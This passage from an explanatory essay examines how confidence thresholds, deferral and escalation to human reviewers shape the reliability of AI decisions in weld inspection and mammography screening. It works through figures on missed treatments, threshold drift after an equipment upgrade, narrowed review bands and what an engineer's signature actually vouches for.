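When the wrong scores were hidden, clinicians no longer gave the unneeded treatments those scores had caused, but they still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Between three cases without AI and their first case with it, everyone in the group with withheld scores had confirmed that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken a deferral to mean the condition was absent, or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had not used decision-support software in their practice and 2 points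 among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference.

In the Serengeti experiment, the AI deferred on the only question on the screen, whereas the clinicians in the other experiment saw a blank next to other results. An engineer would be in the clinicians' position with a report that read "Cracks: accept. Corrosion: accept. Porosity: deferred." A direct instruction, such as "Read the scan for porosity", might work better, but neither study tried one.

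The clinical experiment also gave abstention an advantage it would not have in practice. The researchers knew the right answers and could withhold every wrong score, whereas a real system would show some wrong scores that it had produced with high confidence.

### How a good rule goes bad

Escalated cases are not typical, so a reviewer who sees only those can misjudge how reliable the software is. In the worked example, the software is wrong on one in five of the welds the inspector reviews, but on fewer than one in 20 overall. An inspector who judged the software only by the welds they reviewed would trust it too little on ordinary welds.

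Escalation also changes the share of positive cases. Animals appeared in 46% of the photographs that the Serengeti rule deferred, compared with about 30% of the whole collection. A reviewer's findings therefore have a different predictive value in escalated cases than in ordinary ones, and the organisation can't use escalated cases to estimate the software's overall error rate.

Thresholds can also stop working even if no one changes them. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial AI system on British screening data. After a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment, the share of women the AI would have recalled roughly tripled. Recalibrating the threshold brought the figure down from 47.7% to 13.0%. A hospital that watched only for new versions of the AI would have missed the cause.

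Google's mammography AI also needed its thresholds recalibrated when it ran on live cases at 12 British sites, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

Staff will notice if an AI suddenly recommends recalling half of all patients. They are less likely to notice a drop in scores, because fewer cases reach them and their work gets easier. Counting the cases in each score range every week would reveal either change, and staff can do this without knowing which scores were correct.

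A manager may narrow the band to reduce workload. Suppose 100 of the 200 uncertain welds have a 10% error rate and the other 100 have a 30% error rate, and the manager sends the inspector only the second group. The inspector now catches 18 errors instead of 24. The signed results contain 30 errors, 18 of them in welds that nobody examined, up from eight. If the manager instead keeps the wide band but halves the inspector's time per scan, the catch rate could fall from 60% to 45%, which would also leave 30 errors. That decline would be harder to see, because the records would still show 200 reviewed welds.

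### What the signature covers

In MASAI, a radiologist's signature on a single-read mammogram still meant that the radiologist had looked at it. Leibig and colleagues proposed a system that would fill in a report for each mammogram it confidently classified as normal, for the radiologist to accept. The accepted report would not show whether the radiologist had examined the images first.

Nobody opens the scans of the 800 welds the software was confident about. The engineer who signs for them can't vouch for any individual weld, but could vouch for the procedure. That would mean confirming that the software had a known error rate at these thresholds, that none of the welds was of a type requiring review, and that random audits since the last update were consistent with that rate. Auditors of company accounts already sign on a similar basis, after testing only samples of transactions.

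An engineer can't vouch for the procedure either if they don't know where the thresholds are, when someone last validated them or what the audits found. Somebody else may have settled all of this long before the case arrived, as with the DNA analysts and the hospital doctors.

A sound procedure also doesn't guarantee a sound vessel. If a vessel has 200 welds and the software is confident about 160 of them, a 1% error rate among those 160 means 1.6 wrong results on average and, if errors are independent, an 80% chance of at least one. The owner, who reads one certificate for the whole vessel, can't tell which welds a person examined unless the certificate lists them.
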